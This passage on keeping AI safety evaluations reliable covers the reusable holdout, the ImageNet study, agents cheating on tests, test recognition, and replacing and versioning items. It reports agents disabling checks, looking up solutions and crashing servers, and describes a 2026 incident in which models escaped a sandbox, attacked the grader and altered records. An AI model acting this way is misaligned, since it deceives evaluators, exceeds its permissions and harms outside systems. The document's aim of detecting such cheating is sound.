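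*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that makes a hidden test set last longer. It uses one set that the analyst can see and another that only the procedure can access. For every question, the procedure compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the visible set's answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden set's answer with random noise added. The hidden set can accurately answer a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number of them reveal a disagreement. Once that limit is reached, the evaluator needs new data.

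An evaluator with practice and official sets could do almost the same by returning the practice score whenever the two scores agree. Simpler limits also help, such as allowing each developer two official runs a year or rounding the scores returned. In the coin-flip example with 12,000 items, rounding to the nearest whole percent would give 73% of the filters a score of 50%, and the developer couldn't tell which of those to reverse. The public needs more precise results, so the evaluator could give rounded scores for private runs and publish full counts once, for the released system.

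#### The lesson of ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of this kind of overfitting in image recognition, where many researchers had expected it to be severe after years of comparing models on the same ImageNet images. The team collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that overfitting through repeated use explained little of the fall.

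This is encouraging for a hidden safety test that returns few scores. But the ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images separate from the test images, while language models train on enormous collections of text that may contain the test. The order of the models on ImageNet barely changed, but ERNIE went from first to last once the researchers discounted leaked items. Safety developers can also train a system to refuse whole subjects, a quick fix that image researchers lacked. The ImageNet result is therefore a reason not to assume that repeated scoring has ruined a test, but it doesn't rule out leaks or narrow refusals.

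### Looking up answers during the test

Even new items can't prevent a system from finding answers while it works. This mostly concerns agents, which are systems that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched the records of its own past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report examples from three tests of coding and hacking. The percentages are the least that CAISI could confirm:

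| Test | What the agents did | Share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for solutions and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

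CAISI uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model finds information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming" for cases where it exploits a fault in the scoring. Grader gaming can affect a safety test even when the model has no tools. For example, AILuminate accepts medical or legal advice with a disclaimer whether or not the advice is correct, so a chatbot could pass most of those items by adding a disclaimer to every response.

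Most of these rates are small, but cheating on a few items in a thousand could decide whether a system meets a violation limit of 0.1%. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having language models review the records of every test, because spot checks can miss rare behaviour. CAISI started with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and used people's corrections to refine their instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution to compare with also made them more reliable.

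CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but it allows agents in its hacking tests to install software and visit approved sites. It also rewrote its rules, which had been unclear about what agents could look up. During its investigation, it found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so the same test had been measuring different things.

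Blocking the internet may not be enough for the most capable systems. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they had been attacking the scoring system. It also found altered records, so evaluators can't rely only on records that the system under test could change and need to monitor the barrier around the test separately.

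A system may look up an answer in one run and not in another, so test makers can't rule this out in advance. Angulo and colleagues want the evaluator to report, with every published score, what it did about each of their five routes, and to write "unknown" where it can't tell. In their check of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, only 5% fully described controls on direct leaks, and none covered all five routes.

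### Systems that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test without having seen any of its items. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models are old, and newer ones are probably better at it. Keeping prompts secret from the developer doesn't prevent this, because the model still has to read them. A prompt that names a crime, offers a weak excuse and has no earlier conversation looks like a test even if it is new. Evaluators can make items more realistic by adding ordinary mistakes and irrelevant detail, and can check whether the violation rate is lower when a model mentions that it may be in a test. The best check is to compare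 test results with behaviour in real use, which usually requires the developer's help.

### A routine for replacing items

Replacement is easier if the evaluator writes the reserve items along with the others and assigns items to the practice, official and reserve sets at random, keeping variants of a seed together. The reserve items are then about as hard as those they will replace. An evaluator with 12,000 official items could replace a third of them each year. A reserve of 12,000 would last three years, and no item would stay in use longer than that.

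The evaluator should set the rules for retiring items before it sees any results. It should retire an item, along with its variants, if a copy appears online, a report quotes it, reviewers find it faulty or it reaches its age limit. Retiring items because a particular system failed them would favour that system. Items that every system passes are less useful for ranking, but a sample is worth keeping because a future system might fail them. The evaluator can publish retired items so that native speakers and other outsiders can check their quality.

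#### Linking old and new versions

New items may be harder or easier than the old ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which updates the AIR-Bench prompts to reflect new laws, found its new prompts harder on average than the originals. A system could therefore score worse on the new prompts without having become less safe.

Evaluators can correct for a difference in difficulty between the old and new versions by running reference systems on both. Open-weight models are best for this, because the evaluator can keep an unchanged copy and run it without showing anyone the items. Suppose a reference system has a violation rate of 3.0% on the old version and 3.9% on the new one, which makes the new version 1.3 times as hard. A chatbot had a rate of 2.0% on the old version, and its successor has 2.2% on the new one. Dividing 2.2% by 1.3 gives 1.7%, so the successor seems safer despite its higher raw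 rate. But all four rates contain chance error. With 12,000 items in each version, the improvement is only about 1.5 standard errors, too little to be confident that it is real.

AILuminate's grades already partly make this correction, because dividing by a reference system's rate cancels any change in difficulty that affects every system equally. The Excellent grade is not corrected this way, because its limit is fixed at 0.1%. Harder items can also affect some systems more than others. On AIR-BENCH Live, scores fell most for the models that more readily complied with harmful requests. An evaluator should therefore use several reference systems, some safer than others, and check that they give similar corrections.

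Anchor items, old items kept in the new version, provide another link between the two versions. They are useful for closed systems that the evaluator can't keep a copy of, and they can also reveal leaks. If a system fails on 20 of 2,000 anchor items (1.0%) and 160 of 10,000 new ones (1.6%), the gap is about 2 standard errors. If the reference systems show no such gap, the anchors may have leaked, and the evaluator should leave them out of the score. MLCommons' checklist includes a similar comparison of results on new and old prompts.

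#### Version labels

Every published result needs a version number, which should change whenever the items, the grader or the weights change. Under AILuminate's rules, anyone who publishes a result from a withdrawn version has to call it "obsolete". New results from such a version may be used only for internal development or in scientific papers that also report results from the newest version.

The system needs a version label as much as the test does, because a developer can change a chatbot without changing its name. MLCommons says it retests systems periodically for this reason. If a chatbot's failure rate rises between two tests, the evaluator can run the old items again on the current system. A higher failure rate on those items than in the first test suggests that the system has changed, while an unchanged rate suggests that the new items are harder.
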